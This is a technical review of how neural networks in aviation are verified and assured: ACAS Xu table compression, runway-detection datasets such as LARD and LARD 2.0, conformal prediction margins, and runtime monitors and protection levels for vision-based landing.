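For a large table, W hardly matters and the condition is roughly mb < 1. VCAS uses about 280 bytes per exception, so its network would have to be wrong in fewer than 0.4 per cent of situations to save memory, but it is wrong in 2.2 per cent. Christensen and colleagues propose a more compact format with 17 bytes per exception, which would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. A safety net in that format saves memory if the network is wrong in fewer than about 6 per cent of situations.

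The method would be more useful for the full ACAS Xu, whose table has about 1.2 billion situations in each part and is too large to store even at one byte per situation. But the networks would also have to learn a more complicated table, and Christensen and colleagues warn against using the sizes of their own networks to estimate how large those would be.

A network that discards the scores and outputs only the best advisory also does not support two calculations that Julian and colleagues describe. ACAS Xu adds up scores over several possible positions of the other aircraft, because its sensors are imprecise, and it can also combine scores for several aircraft at once.

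The guarantee applies only to the situations in the table, so in flight the software rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the table. In the HCAS table, these values are 25 feet apart for the closest aircraft and 8,000 feet apart for the most distant. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu also covered the values in between. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes, used verifiers to try to prove agreement throughout each box, and stored the table's answer for any box where the proof failed. They did this for only one vertical-separation time and one pair of speeds.

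A developer also has to specify the operating domain in which such a guarantee applies. Christensen and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), list the network's inputs and the range of each, such as 0 to 56,000 feet for distance. The DLR study of the compressed system PYCASX describes its domain by conditions such as weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Christensen and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent for their purposes, which is reasonable for proving that the network agrees with a table, because the calculation receives only numbers and fog does not change it. The same assumption would not be reasonable for showing that the aircraft avoids a collision, since a pilot who reacts too slowly may collide even if every advisory matches the table.

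### A stopping distance that is never too short

Underestimating a stopping distance is more dangerous than overestimating it, because a missed alarm is worse than a false one. Airbus researchers have worked on surrogate models that estimate braking distance with a guaranteed margin against underestimation.

Such a margin is possible even though a verifier for ReLU networks cannot handle the original calculation g directly. Suppose engineers know that g(v) always increases with speed v. They divide the speeds into small intervals and calculate g at the top of each one. Between v₁ and v₂, the true distance is never more than g(v₂), so the verifier only has to prove that the network's output f(v) is at least this constant for every v in the interval. If this succeeds for every interval, f never underestimates g.

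The distance the network has to add depends on the width of the intervals. In the earlier example of a wet runway, the aeroplane needed 1,633 metres to stop from 70 metres per second and had 67 metres to spare. At 71 metres per second, it would need 1,680 metres. With intervals of 1 metre per second, the network would therefore have to add as much as 47 metres, which uses most of the 67. With intervals of 0.1 metres per second, it would have to add less than 5 metres.

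More inputs make this harder. Four inputs with 100 intervals each give 100 million boxes to verify, although engineers could use wider boxes where the distance changes slowly. The proof also assumes that g increases with each input, or at least that engineers know whether it increases or decreases. Physics supports this for speed and tailwind, but engineers would have to check it for the complete calculation, including any corrections in its code.

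### Small pixel changes, fog and new runways

The same verifiers can work on image networks. They are usually used to check whether a network is robust around a particular image, meaning that it gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by no more than a set amount. The size of the network no longer rules this out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN resolved all 18 cases for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million adjustable numbers. But it resolved only 125 of 200 for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, although these had fewer than 80,000 adjustable numbers. In a benchmark named after Collins Aerospace, it found counterexamples to all six properties tested on a network that takes 1.2 million inputs.

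Even when a robustness proof succeeds, it covers very little of what happens to a camera in flight. Suppose a proof allows each pixel to change by 2 levels out of 255. A simple model of fog mixes the original picture with grey:

new brightness = 0.7 × old brightness + 0.3 × 200.

Asphalt with a brightness of 60 becomes 102. This is a change of 42 levels, far outside the range of the proof.

Increasing δ to 42 would not help. If the grass beside the runway has a brightness of 90, the permitted changes could bring both the grass and the asphalt to 75, and the edge of the runway would disappear. No network could find it in that image, so the property would be false.

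A better approach is to treat the amount of fog as an input. If t is the fraction of the original picture that remains, each pixel's brightness is t × old + (1 − t) × 200. A verifier can then check every t from 0.7 to 1 with one variable instead of hundreds of thousands. The result applies only to one photograph with even fog, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

A different runway would require a new photograph and another proof, and engineers have no formula for the set of all runway images. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by replacing the camera with a mathematical model that produces images.

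### A trained generator in place of the camera

Boeing's research network TaxiNet uses a camera image of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, d, and the angle between its heading and the centreline, θ. To verify such a network, researchers train a second network, the generator G, to produce an image from d, θ and a few more numbers, z, that control features such as light and shadow. They then connect the generator's output to the input of the image network, N.

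The combined network, N(G(d, θ, z)), has only a few inputs, all with known ranges. Its output can also be compared with the right answer, because d and θ are among the inputs. A verifier can therefore try to prove a property such as "for every d within 5 metres of the centreline, every θ up to 10 degrees and every z in its range, the estimate of d is within 1 metre of the true value".

Researchers can extend this to the aircraft's movement. They divide the values of d and θ into small boxes and calculate every estimate the network could produce for each box. They use these estimates to work out the possible steering commands, and then where the aircraft could be a moment later. If no sequence of boxes leads off the taxiway, they have proved that the modelled aircraft stays on it.

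The competition provides some evidence that verifiers can handle networks that contain image generators. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of networks in which a generator draws the view from a car, showing another vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network examines the picture. These networks have up to 68 million adjustable numbers but only five inputs. In the 2024 competition, α,β-CROWN answered all 21 questions in an earlier version of this set, proving the property in 8 cases and finding a counterexample in 13.

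The main objection is that the proof concerns generated images, and the generator was trained on the developer's own recordings. If those recordings contained no wet taxiways, the generator may never produce images of them, and the proof would then not cover them. The generator may also produce images that no camera would record, so a counterexample may be irrelevant to real taxiing.

A developer could get a stronger result by measuring how much real photographs differ from the closest generated ones and proving that the network tolerates that much extra variation in every pixel. But this makes every pixel an input again, and if the difference is large, verification has the same problem as with fog.

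### A camera model built from geometry

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, replace the trained generator with equations. Their method estimates a camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign or runway marking. In a simple camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, a point that is X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears

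u = fX / Z

pixels from the centre of the picture.

The model applies equations of this kind to each corner of the object, works out which pixels lie inside the resulting shape, and combines the parts into a black-and-white picture. The camera's specifications and the object's dimensions determine all the model's numbers, so it needs no training. The developer uses it to produce training pictures for a separate network, which estimates the pose and is the only part that runs on the vehicle.

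Santa Cruz and colleagues guarantee a maximum error for every pose in a chosen region, including poses that were not in the training data. The guarantee has these conditions:

- The developer has calibrated the camera, and the object is flat and has a known shape.
- The whole object is in view.
- Any two poses that produce the same picture are close together.
- The real picture differs from the model's picture by no more than a set amount, the pixel-noise budget.

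The third condition excludes some symmetrical objects. A plain rectangle looks the same from either end, so the developer has to restrict the region to approaches from one direction. At a distance of 3 kilometres, moving the camera several metres may also leave every pixel unchanged, and no network could then tell the two positions apart. This ambiguity limits how small the guaranteed error can be.

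A proof of this type can start from a grid of positions. Let p be the camera's true position and q the nearest position on the grid. Then

error at p ≤ distance from p to q + error at q + c × k,

where k is the number of pixels that differ between the two pictures and c is the most that one pixel can change the estimate. Suppose that q is at most 0.5 metres away, the error there is 1 metre, 20 pixels differ and c is 0.05 metres. The error at p is then at most 2.5 metres. A noise budget of 10 pixels raises the limit to 3 metres. If fog hides half the runway, hundreds of pixels differ and the limit no longer applies.

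Santa Cruz and colleagues also handle other objects in the picture by adding a stage that detects the target, with its own guarantee, and a filter that removes pixels the target could not have produced. In a test with an event camera, which records changes in brightness, the error in the estimated pose relative to a traffic sign stayed within the guaranteed bound.

Missing training images cannot leave gaps in this model, but the objection that the proof is only as good as the model still applies. A real camera records shades and colours, so something has to identify the runway pixels before the method can start. Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest that existing image-recognition networks could do this, and the paper's guarantee applies if the resulting black-and-white picture is within the noise budget. Much of the difficulty of recognising a runway therefore lies in meeting that condition,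 which the proof does not cover.

A developer can measure whether this condition holds. An aircraft with accurate position equipment could record a series of approaches, and software could draw the ideal image for each position and count the pixels that differ from the real one. If the count stayed within the budget throughout 300 independent approaches, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the chance of exceeding it would be about 1 per cent per approach. This evidence is statistical, so it depends on how well the recordings sample weather and runways. However, it concerns only the camera and the step that picks out the runway, so the developer could retrain the network that estimates the pose, repeat the proof and reuse the same recordings.

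## Experiments on runway images

A proof about an image network usually doesn't show how well the network finds a runway in a real picture. Researchers measure this by running networks on pictures where they already know the right answer. Most public experiments test the first network step in a landing system like Daedalean's, which is to draw a box around the runway so that software can crop the picture.

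### The first LARD dataset

Daedalean did not disclose its networks or its training images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) found no open collection of runway pictures taken from the front of an approaching aircraft, so they published one, called LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Most of the pictures come from Google Earth Studio, which turns satellite images into a view from any chosen point.

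| Part of the dataset | Pictures | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, synthetic | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, synthetic | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

The real pictures are frames from videos of landings, and the researchers marked the runway corners in them by hand. For the synthetic pictures, software uses the camera's position and the runway's coordinates to calculate where the corners appear. Once someone has located a runway's corners, the software can label any number of synthetic pictures of that runway.

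Ducoffe and colleagues defined the operating domain as a cone of positions leading to the runway. The aircraft is within 4 degrees of the centreline and between 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the aiming point, a marking 300 metres past the start of the runway. The domain also limits the approach angle and the aircraft's pitch, roll and heading. The task assumes clear daylight, standard striped markings and a runway entirely in view. This last assumption conflicts with the minimum distance, because an aircraft 150 metres from the aiming point is already over the runway, with two of the runway's corners behind it.

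### Scoring a box

The experiments compare the network's box with the true one by their overlap, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The sign classifier's monitor used the same ratio. A box counts as correct if the overlap reaches a threshold, often 0.5.

Average precision combines the results for a whole test set. The network attaches a confidence to each box, and software goes through the boxes from the most to the least confident. At each point it calculates two shares:

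- **Precision:** the share of boxes so far that are correct.
- **Recall:** the share of all runways found so far.

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are three runways, and the network outputs a correct box, then a wrong one, then another correct one. Precision is 1 when the network finds the first runway and 2/3 when it finds the second. It never finds the third, so the score is (1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3, or about 0.56. A stricter version averages this score over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

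The strict score is harsh on distant runways. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long fills a box of about 7 by 16 pixels from 6 kilometres away. If the network's box is one pixel too far to the side, the overlap is

(6 × 16) / (8 × 16) = 0.75.

From 280 metres away the same runway is about 142 pixels wide, and the same error leaves an overlap of 0.99.

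### From pixels to metres

Neither overlap nor average precision is a distance in metres, which is what a landing system needs. By the earlier camera equation with focal length f, a runway of width W at distance Z has a width in pixels of

w = fW / Z, so Z = fW / w.

An error of one pixel in w therefore changes the estimated distance by about Z / w, or Z² / (fW), so doubling the distance quadruples the error.

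The earlier estimate for a 45-metre runway at 3 kilometres was 59 pixels and about 50 metres per pixel, based on 4,096 pixels spread evenly over 60 degrees. With a flat sensor, the focal length is 2,048 / tan 30°, or about 3,547 pixels, which gives 53 pixels and 56 metres per pixel.

| Distance | Width in a 4,096-pixel picture | Distance error per pixel | Width in a 1,024-pixel picture | Distance error per pixel |
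|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 27 pixels | 225 m | 7 pixels | 900 m |
| 3 km | 53 pixels | 56 m | 13 pixels | 225 m |
| 1 km | 160 pixels | 6 m | 40 pixels | 25 m |
| 280 m | 570 pixels | 0.5 m | 142 pixels | 2 m |

A real system uses all four corners and combines successive pictures, so it does not have to depend on the width alone. But Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), who trained a network to locate runway corners, reach a similar conclusion in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They estimate that corner errors of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's calculated position wrong by hundreds of metres, mainly along the approach.

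Corner error is the distance in pixels between a predicted corner and the true one. It is closer to what the landing system needs than overlap is, but its average can also mislead. If both near corners are one pixel too far right in the 4,096-pixel picture at 3 kilometres, the runway appears to have moved sideways by less than a metre. If one is a pixel too far left and the other a pixel too far right, the average corner error is still one pixel, but the width is wrong by two pixels and the estimated distance by about 110 metres.

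### LARD 2.0

Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, built a larger dataset of about 110,000 synthetic pictures. They used three sources of satellite imagery (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Each source supplied between about 18,000 pictures (Bing Maps) and about 26,000 (Flight Simulator). Each picture is 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

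The first dataset covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial traffic. Bougacha and colleagues started from the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 with good enough imagery. They put half the airports in the training set and half in the test set, so that no network would be tested on a runway used in its training.

They also redefined the cone:

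| | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 150 m to 5.6 km from the aiming point | 280 m to 6 km from the start of the runway |
| Angle to either side of the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Approach angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Heading away from the runway's direction | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2.5 km |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° beyond 4.5 km, then 15°, then 10° in the last 2.5 km |
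| Pitch | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |

Of the new cone's angles, only the one to the side of the centreline has a narrower range than before, though Bougacha and colleagues call the cone tighter. At 6 kilometres the cone is about 630 metres wide and extends from about 200 to 570 metres above the runway. For each runway and image source, software picks ten random positions in each of three distance bands. Every position within a band's limits is equally likely, but real approaches cluster around the normal path, so an average over these pictures does not represent an average over real flights.

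Labelling was harder with several image sources than with one, because the same coordinates can appear in slightly different places in each. An error of a few metres at a corner makes a label useless. The researchers took a picture from directly above each end of each runway, used a network to find the corners in it, and calculated separate coordinates for every source. They treated missing or badly degraded markings as faults in the imagery and discarded those pictures, which may also have removed some runways whose paint really was worn.

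A picture can show several parallel runways, and the software labels each one by the aircraft's position relative to it. A runway is in the domain if the aircraft is inside its cone. It is in an "extended" domain if some value is between one and two times its limit. Bougacha and colleagues trained two copies of YOLOv8, a later model from the same family as the sign classifier's first network, to test whether the training data should include these borderline runways.

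| Runways labelled in training | Strict score, in-domain runways | Strict score, all labelled runways | Borderline runways found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 57% |
| In-domain and borderline | 0.627 | 0.694 | 95% |

The second network appears worse on in-domain runways mainly because each borderline runway it finds counts as a false alarm. When Bougacha and colleagues stopped counting these detections as mistakes, the two networks scored 0.688 and 0.698. Much of the original difference therefore came from the definition of the domain.

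Another weakness of average precision is that it gives little weight to wrong boxes with low confidence. The first network drew 80,002 boxes on test pictures that contain only 61,788 labelled runways, so at least 18,000 boxes matched no labelled runway. Its in-domain score was still 0.967 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. A landing system has to ignore boxes below some confidence limit, and the score does not show how many runways the system would then miss.

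To compare image sources, the researchers trained 11 copies of a newer network, YOLOv11: five on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. The network trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane pictures but badly on the others, a weakness that testing on X-Plane pictures alone would not have revealed. The network trained only on Google Earth was the best of the single-source networks. Bing Maps and ArcGIS both lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, and networks trained on one did fairly well on pictures from the other.

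### Failures that an average hides

If a network were tested on 130 airports, half of those in LARD 2.0, and each had the same number of runways, it could miss every runway at one airport and still find 99.2 per cent of the total. A developer would notice the failure only by listing the results for each airport.

An overall score can hide much worse results at long distances. Bougacha and colleagues leave scores by distance to future work, but *YOLO-RWY* (2024) gives some for the original LARD, comparing YOLOv8 with a version modified for runways. Both networks became less accurate as the distance grew. On real pictures taken in ordinary conditions, YOLOv8 had a strict score of 0.586. For the pictures taken 80 to 160 seconds before landing, the modifications raised the score by 683 per cent. Since no score can exceed 1, YOLOv8 scored at most 0.13 on those pictures.

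Part of this failure may come from the training data. At 70 metres per second, an aircraft 80 seconds from landing is 5.6 kilometres away, which is the far limit of LARD's cone. Most of these pictures were probably taken farther out than any the network had trained on, which the overall score of 0.586 does not show.

### From synthetic pictures to real ones

The networks in *YOLO-RWY* were trained only on synthetic images, so the results also measure how well such networks perform on real ones. The difficult real images include rain, snow, fog, backlight and poor light. The table gives strict scores for the modified network, which was trained on images shrunk to 640 pixels and tested at two image sizes.

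| Test pictures | Tested at 640 pixels | Tested at 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.760 | 0.785 |
| Real, ordinary conditions | 0.611 | 0.744 |
| Real, difficult conditions | 0.413 | 0.517 |

The network's score is 0.149 lower on ordinary real pictures than on synthetic ones at the smaller image size, but only 0.041 lower at the larger size, without any retraining. Much of the apparent gap therefore seems to come from the size of the runway in the picture rather than its appearance. Many of LARD's real pictures are 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking them to 640 pixels removes more detail than shrinking the synthetic ones, whose longer side is 2,648 pixels.

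For difficult conditions, a loss of 0.268 remains at the larger size. At the smaller size, further training that included the ordinary real pictures raised the score for these conditions from 0.413 to 0.582.

Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, had access to private photographs from an aircraft flying approaches in the United States. They trained one network on 1,000 real daytime pictures from 19 airports and others on 10,000 synthetic pictures from 199 airports, made with X-Plane, or on both kinds together. Half the synthetic pictures showed night. The tests used 200 real pictures by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. These are strict scores out of 100:

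| Training pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only, all by day | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic only, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with an added term for similarity | 67.5 | 43.8 |

The added term in the last row penalises the network during training if its internal values for a real runway differ much from those for a synthetic one. It improved only slightly on simple mixing.

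Night is the clearest measured example of a change in light that makes a network fail. The runway keeps its shape, but its lamps are visible instead of its surface and paint. Testing the first network only by day would not reveal the problem, and if 5 per cent of the test pictures showed night, the overall score would fall by only about two points. Training on synthetic night pictures recovered much of the loss, but even the best network scored about 24 points lower by night than by day.

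The synthetic set had ten times as many pictures and airports as the real one, and all the networks had been trained on ordinary photographs before runway images. The nearly equal daytime scores in the first two rows therefore do not show that a synthetic picture is as useful as a real one. Still, X-Plane pictures prepared a network for real photographs better than the LARD 2.0 results would suggest. Those results compare X-Plane with other synthetic sources, so a poor score there does not necessarily mean a poor score on real photographs.

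Eight airports are also a small sample. If one airport in ten had some feature that caused the network to make errors, there would be a 43 per cent chance that none of the eight had it.

### Deliberate changes to the picture

Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate which small change to each pixel will increase its error most. One common method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

where x is the original picture, L is the network's error and ε is the size of the change.

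Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) applied seven such methods to LARD in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. They trained a network on pairs of original and altered pictures to make it resistant. Its average error rose from 19.5 to 21.4 per cent on synthetic pictures and from 26.3 to 29.0 per cent on real ones. The error combines the aircraft's distance and five angles into one percentage, so it cannot be converted into metres.

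The small increases are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers altered the training and test pictures with the same methods. A network can resist familiar changes and still fail on a new kind. Even without an attack, the network did worse on real photographs than on synthetic pictures, and the difference of 6.8 percentage points was larger than the effect of the attacks on synthetic pictures.

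### A margin that contains the runway

A box can overlap the runway well and still cut off a corner, which the next step then cannot locate in the cropped picture. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) tested two small YOLO networks for this problem on LARD. YOLOv5 had an average precision of 96.9 per cent under the usual overlap rule, but only 0.8 per cent when its box also had to contain the whole true box.

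The fall occurs because training pulls each edge of the box towards its true position, which may leave the edge just inside that position about as often as just outside. If the four edges were independent, all four would be outside in only about one picture in 16.

Conformal prediction corrects this by adding a margin, whose size is calculated from images not used in training. Let α be the failure rate the developer will accept.

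1. Run the frozen network on n held-out pictures with known boxes.
2. For each side of each box, measure how far the edge would have to move outwards to reach the true edge. The value is negative if the edge is already far enough out.
3. Sort the n values for each side from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α/4)(n + 1), rounded up. This is the margin for that side.
4. In use, move each side of every new box outwards by its margin.

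The new box then contains the whole true box with probability at least 1 − α. With 999 held-out pictures and α = 0.1, the margin for the left side is the 975th smallest of the 999 values. If the new picture comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It exceeds the margin only if it takes one of the last 25, a chance of 2.5 per cent. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) also divides α by four, because if each side fails at most 2.5 per cent of the time, the chance that any of the four fails is at most 10 per cent. The argument does not depend on how the network works.

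Zouzou and colleagues set α at 0.3, so they aimed to contain the true box in 70 per cent of cases. They achieved 73.9 to 77.1 per cent, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. YOLOv5's score under the stricter rule rose from 0.8 to about 57 per cent. Three failures in ten would hardly be acceptable in a landing system, and a lower α needs wider margins and more pictures. At α = 10⁻⁴, step 3 gives no margin with fewer than 39,999 held-out pictures.

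They also compared the two networks picture by picture and found no clear correlation in how well their boxes overlapped the true box. This is mildly encouraging for designs like the two-network sign classifier, which depend on different networks making different mistakes. But both networks' boxes usually overlapped the true box well, so the comparison gives little information about pictures in which both miss the runway.

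The guarantee covers only runways that the network detects. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) makes the same point about a network that detects railway signals. Adding a margin to that network's boxes raised the share of detected signals entirely inside them from 10.6 to 92.1 per cent. If a runway network misses 5 per cent of runways and its enlarged boxes fully contain 90 per cent of the others, 85.5 per cent of all runways are fully inside a box.

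The guarantee is also an average, as *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) explains for the same railway task. If half the pictures showed near runways and half showed distant ones, the boxes could contain 95 per cent of the near runways and 45 per cent of the distant ones and still meet a target of 70 per cent. Zouzou and colleagues' result has the same problem, because about 96 per cent of LARD's test pictures are synthetic and the rest are real. With that mixture, a success rate of 81 per cent on the synthetic pictures would give 77 per cent overall even if the boxes failed on every real one.

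The argument about places in the order assumes that the held-out pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. A new airport can break this assumption. If the held-out pictures all show dry asphalt in open country, the values for pictures of a snow-covered runway between buildings may exceed the margin far more often than 2.5 per cent of the time. Randomly dividing pictures from the same runways between the held-out set and the test set would not reveal the problem.

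A developer can instead treat each airport as one example, using the largest value for each side among all its pictures. The guarantee then covers every picture in the sample from a new airport, provided that the developer chose the airports so that the new one is exchangeable with them. But this leaves far fewer examples. With 40 airports, the lowest failure rate the method can guarantee is 4/41, or about 10 per cent. Guaranteeing 1 per cent would take 399 airports not used for training, but LARD 2.0 has only 260 in total.

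## Experiments with monitors that check an image estimate in flight

A conformal margin holds on average over many images, but a crew on approach needs to know whether the current estimate is good enough to use. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks each of the network's outputs during flight and accepts or rejects it.

### Estimator, monitor and fallback

Runtime assurance is a way to use a component that nobody has fully verified. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a monitor that decides whether a high-performance but untrusted controller may run the system or a safe controller should take over. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft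 within the limits of that simpler design.

A landing system could have these parts:

- **Estimator:** the camera and network, which report the aircraft's position.
- **Monitor:** a simpler program that looks for signs of a bad estimate.
- **Switch:** the logic that blocks a rejected estimate.
- **Fallback:** an alert telling the crew to ignore the display, guidance from another sensor, or a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the approach and climbs away.

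Using a monitor moves much of the verification work from the network to the other parts of the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one approach that requires extensive verification of the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. Another makes no assumptions about the backup controller, because the system keeps a recently computed safe trajectory that it can return to at any time.

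The switch to the fallback also has to happen in time. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on a 3-degree approach sinks about 3.7 metres every second, so it loses 11 metres of height during a three-second delay before the switch.

Monitoring a camera-based position estimate is harder than monitoring a flight controller, where the monitor can measure the aircraft's speed or bank angle and compare it with a limit. Checking a position estimate the same way would require the true position, and an aircraft that already had a fully trusted position would not need the camera. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for indirect signs of error.

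### How good the monitor has to be

Suppose one landing in 1,000 has a bad estimate. The monitor catches 99 per cent of the bad estimates and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones. In 100,000 landings, this gives:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good estimate | 98,901 | 999 |
| Bad estimate | 1 | 99 |

One landing in 100,000 has a bad estimate that passes undetected. If each flight lasts two hours, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which would be low enough for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one.

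False alarms affect only one good landing in 100, but they account for 999 of the 1,098 rejections. A crew that sees ten false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms.

These rates are per landing, not per picture. If the monitor had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each of the 500 pictures in an approach, more than 99 per cent of good approaches would include at least one false alarm. The switch could wait for several rejections in a row, but the aircraft loses height while it waits.

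Showing that a monitor catches 99 per cent of bad estimates is also difficult. The monitor would have to catch about 300 independent bad estimates without missing any to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence. If one landing in 1,000 produced a bad estimate, collecting 300 of them would take about 300,000 landings. Researchers therefore create faults artificially, and the results apply to real flights only if real faults look similar.

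### Runway corners with an uncertainty for each

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses the runway's known shape. A network takes an image crop of 224 by 224 pixels and finds the runway's four corners. For each corner, it also outputs two standard deviations, σ, one for the horizontal position and one for the vertical, as measures of uncertainty.

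The network produces a coarse grid of scores for each corner. A step called soft argmax turns the scores h into weights P that add up to 1, then takes the weighted average of the grid positions:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(hᵢⱼ) / Σ exp(h), x̂ = Σ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ.

If columns 10, 11 and 12 have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, their weighted average is 11.1. The network can therefore place a corner between positions on the grid, which is much coarser than the picture.

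The researchers compared this method with a conventional final layer on three standard image networks, using LARD pictures. The average errors in pixels were:

| Network | Conventional final layer | Soft argmax |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

All the models processed between 30 and 60 pictures a second on an ordinary laptop.

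No label tells the network what σ should be. It learns σ from a penalty that, in its usual form for a coordinate with error e, is

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ.

For an error of 2 pixels, the penalty is 2.0 if σ is 1, about 1.2 if σ is 2 and about 1.5 if σ is 4. The penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the network's errors. The formula printed in the paper gives the logarithm twice the weight used here. If the training software did the same, σ would tend to be about 30 per cent too small.

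The monitor relies on these values, so the researchers tested their calibration. If a network is calibrated, its 90 per cent ranges contain the true coordinate 90 per cent of the time. A network can pass this test even if its ranges are always very wide, so they also checked that σ was small. It was typically about 1 pixel. The ResNet18 version was close to calibrated but slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing every σ by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use.

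The training set had 10,093 pictures and the validation set 1,261. The researchers split the pictures at random, apparently not by runway, so the calibration could be worse at a new airport.

### Testing the leftover mismatch

Satellite receivers have a similar problem, because one faulty satellite can corrupt the calculated position. A receiver needs four satellites to work out its position and the time. With five or more, it can check whether the signals agree. This check is called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM).

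Four runway corners give eight measurements, two for each corner. The aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves the monitor two spare measurements for checking.

1. Find the pose that best explains the corners, giving less weight to those with a large σ.
2. Calculate where the runway's known corners would appear from that pose.
3. Subtract these positions from the network's corners to get the leftover mismatches r.
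4. Divide each mismatch by its σ, square the results and add them up: S = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)².
5. Reject the estimate if S exceeds a limit t.

If the errors are independent, follow bell curves and have the stated σ, then S follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. The false-alarm rate is then simply

P(S > t) = e^(−t/2).

A limit of 9.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and a limit of 23 gives one in 100,000.

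These rates depend heavily on calibration. If the true standard deviations are 20 per cent larger than the network's, S grows by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. The 1 per cent rate becomes about 4 per cent, and the rate of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 3,000. If the network is underconfident, so that its σ is too large, the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects but then contradict themselves by saying that slight underconfidence is safer because it keeps the test sensitive.

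To test the monitor, they calculated S for the validation pictures, then repeated the calculation as if the network had misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres. The values without the fault closely followed the expected distribution, and the values with it were clearly separate from them. But they reported no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and tested only one size and type of fault.

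Simple geometry suggests that this fault would be much harder to detect in some pictures. One example is a runway 45 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, seen from 3 kilometres away and 157 metres up with the earlier 4,096-pixel camera. Placing the far end 184 metres too close moves it down the picture by about 3 pixels. A pose about 6 metres lower, with a slightly different pitch, accounts for nearly all of that movement. The main remaining sign is that the far end looks 0.8 pixels too wide, which is less than the normal error. The study plots all its pictures together, so it does not show how detection changes with distance.

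The monitor also cannot detect errors that move all the corners together. If every corner is 5 pixels too far right, the software will estimate that the aircraft is pointing in a slightly different direction, and the corners will fit that estimate almost perfectly.

### How large an undetected error could be

A satellite receiver with RAIM also calculates a protection level, an upper bound on the position error that allows for a fault the test has missed. The true error may exceed it only with a small, stated probability. If the protection level is larger than the operation can tolerate, the system reports that it is unavailable.

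Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate such limits for runway corners. For each direction, the protection level is

PL = g × λ + k × σ_pose.

- g is the most that a fault can move the estimate for each unit of mismatch it leaves behind.
- λ is the largest mismatch from a fault that the test could still miss with more than the allowed probability.
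- k × σ_pose allows for ordinary noise.

In a simulation, a camera of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, with a typical error of 1 pixel in each coordinate, approached a runway 50 metres wide. At a distance of 2 kilometres, the protection level along the approach was more than 700 metres. The sideways and vertical protection levels were 24 to 52 metres, still large compared with the width of the runway.

The limit along the approach is so large because moving closer and changing pitch have almost the same effect on the picture. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the limits at 2 kilometres fall to less than 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres in height. But this calculation treats the supplied orientation as exact. With the simulated camera, a pitch error of 0.1 degrees moves the picture by about 13 pixels.

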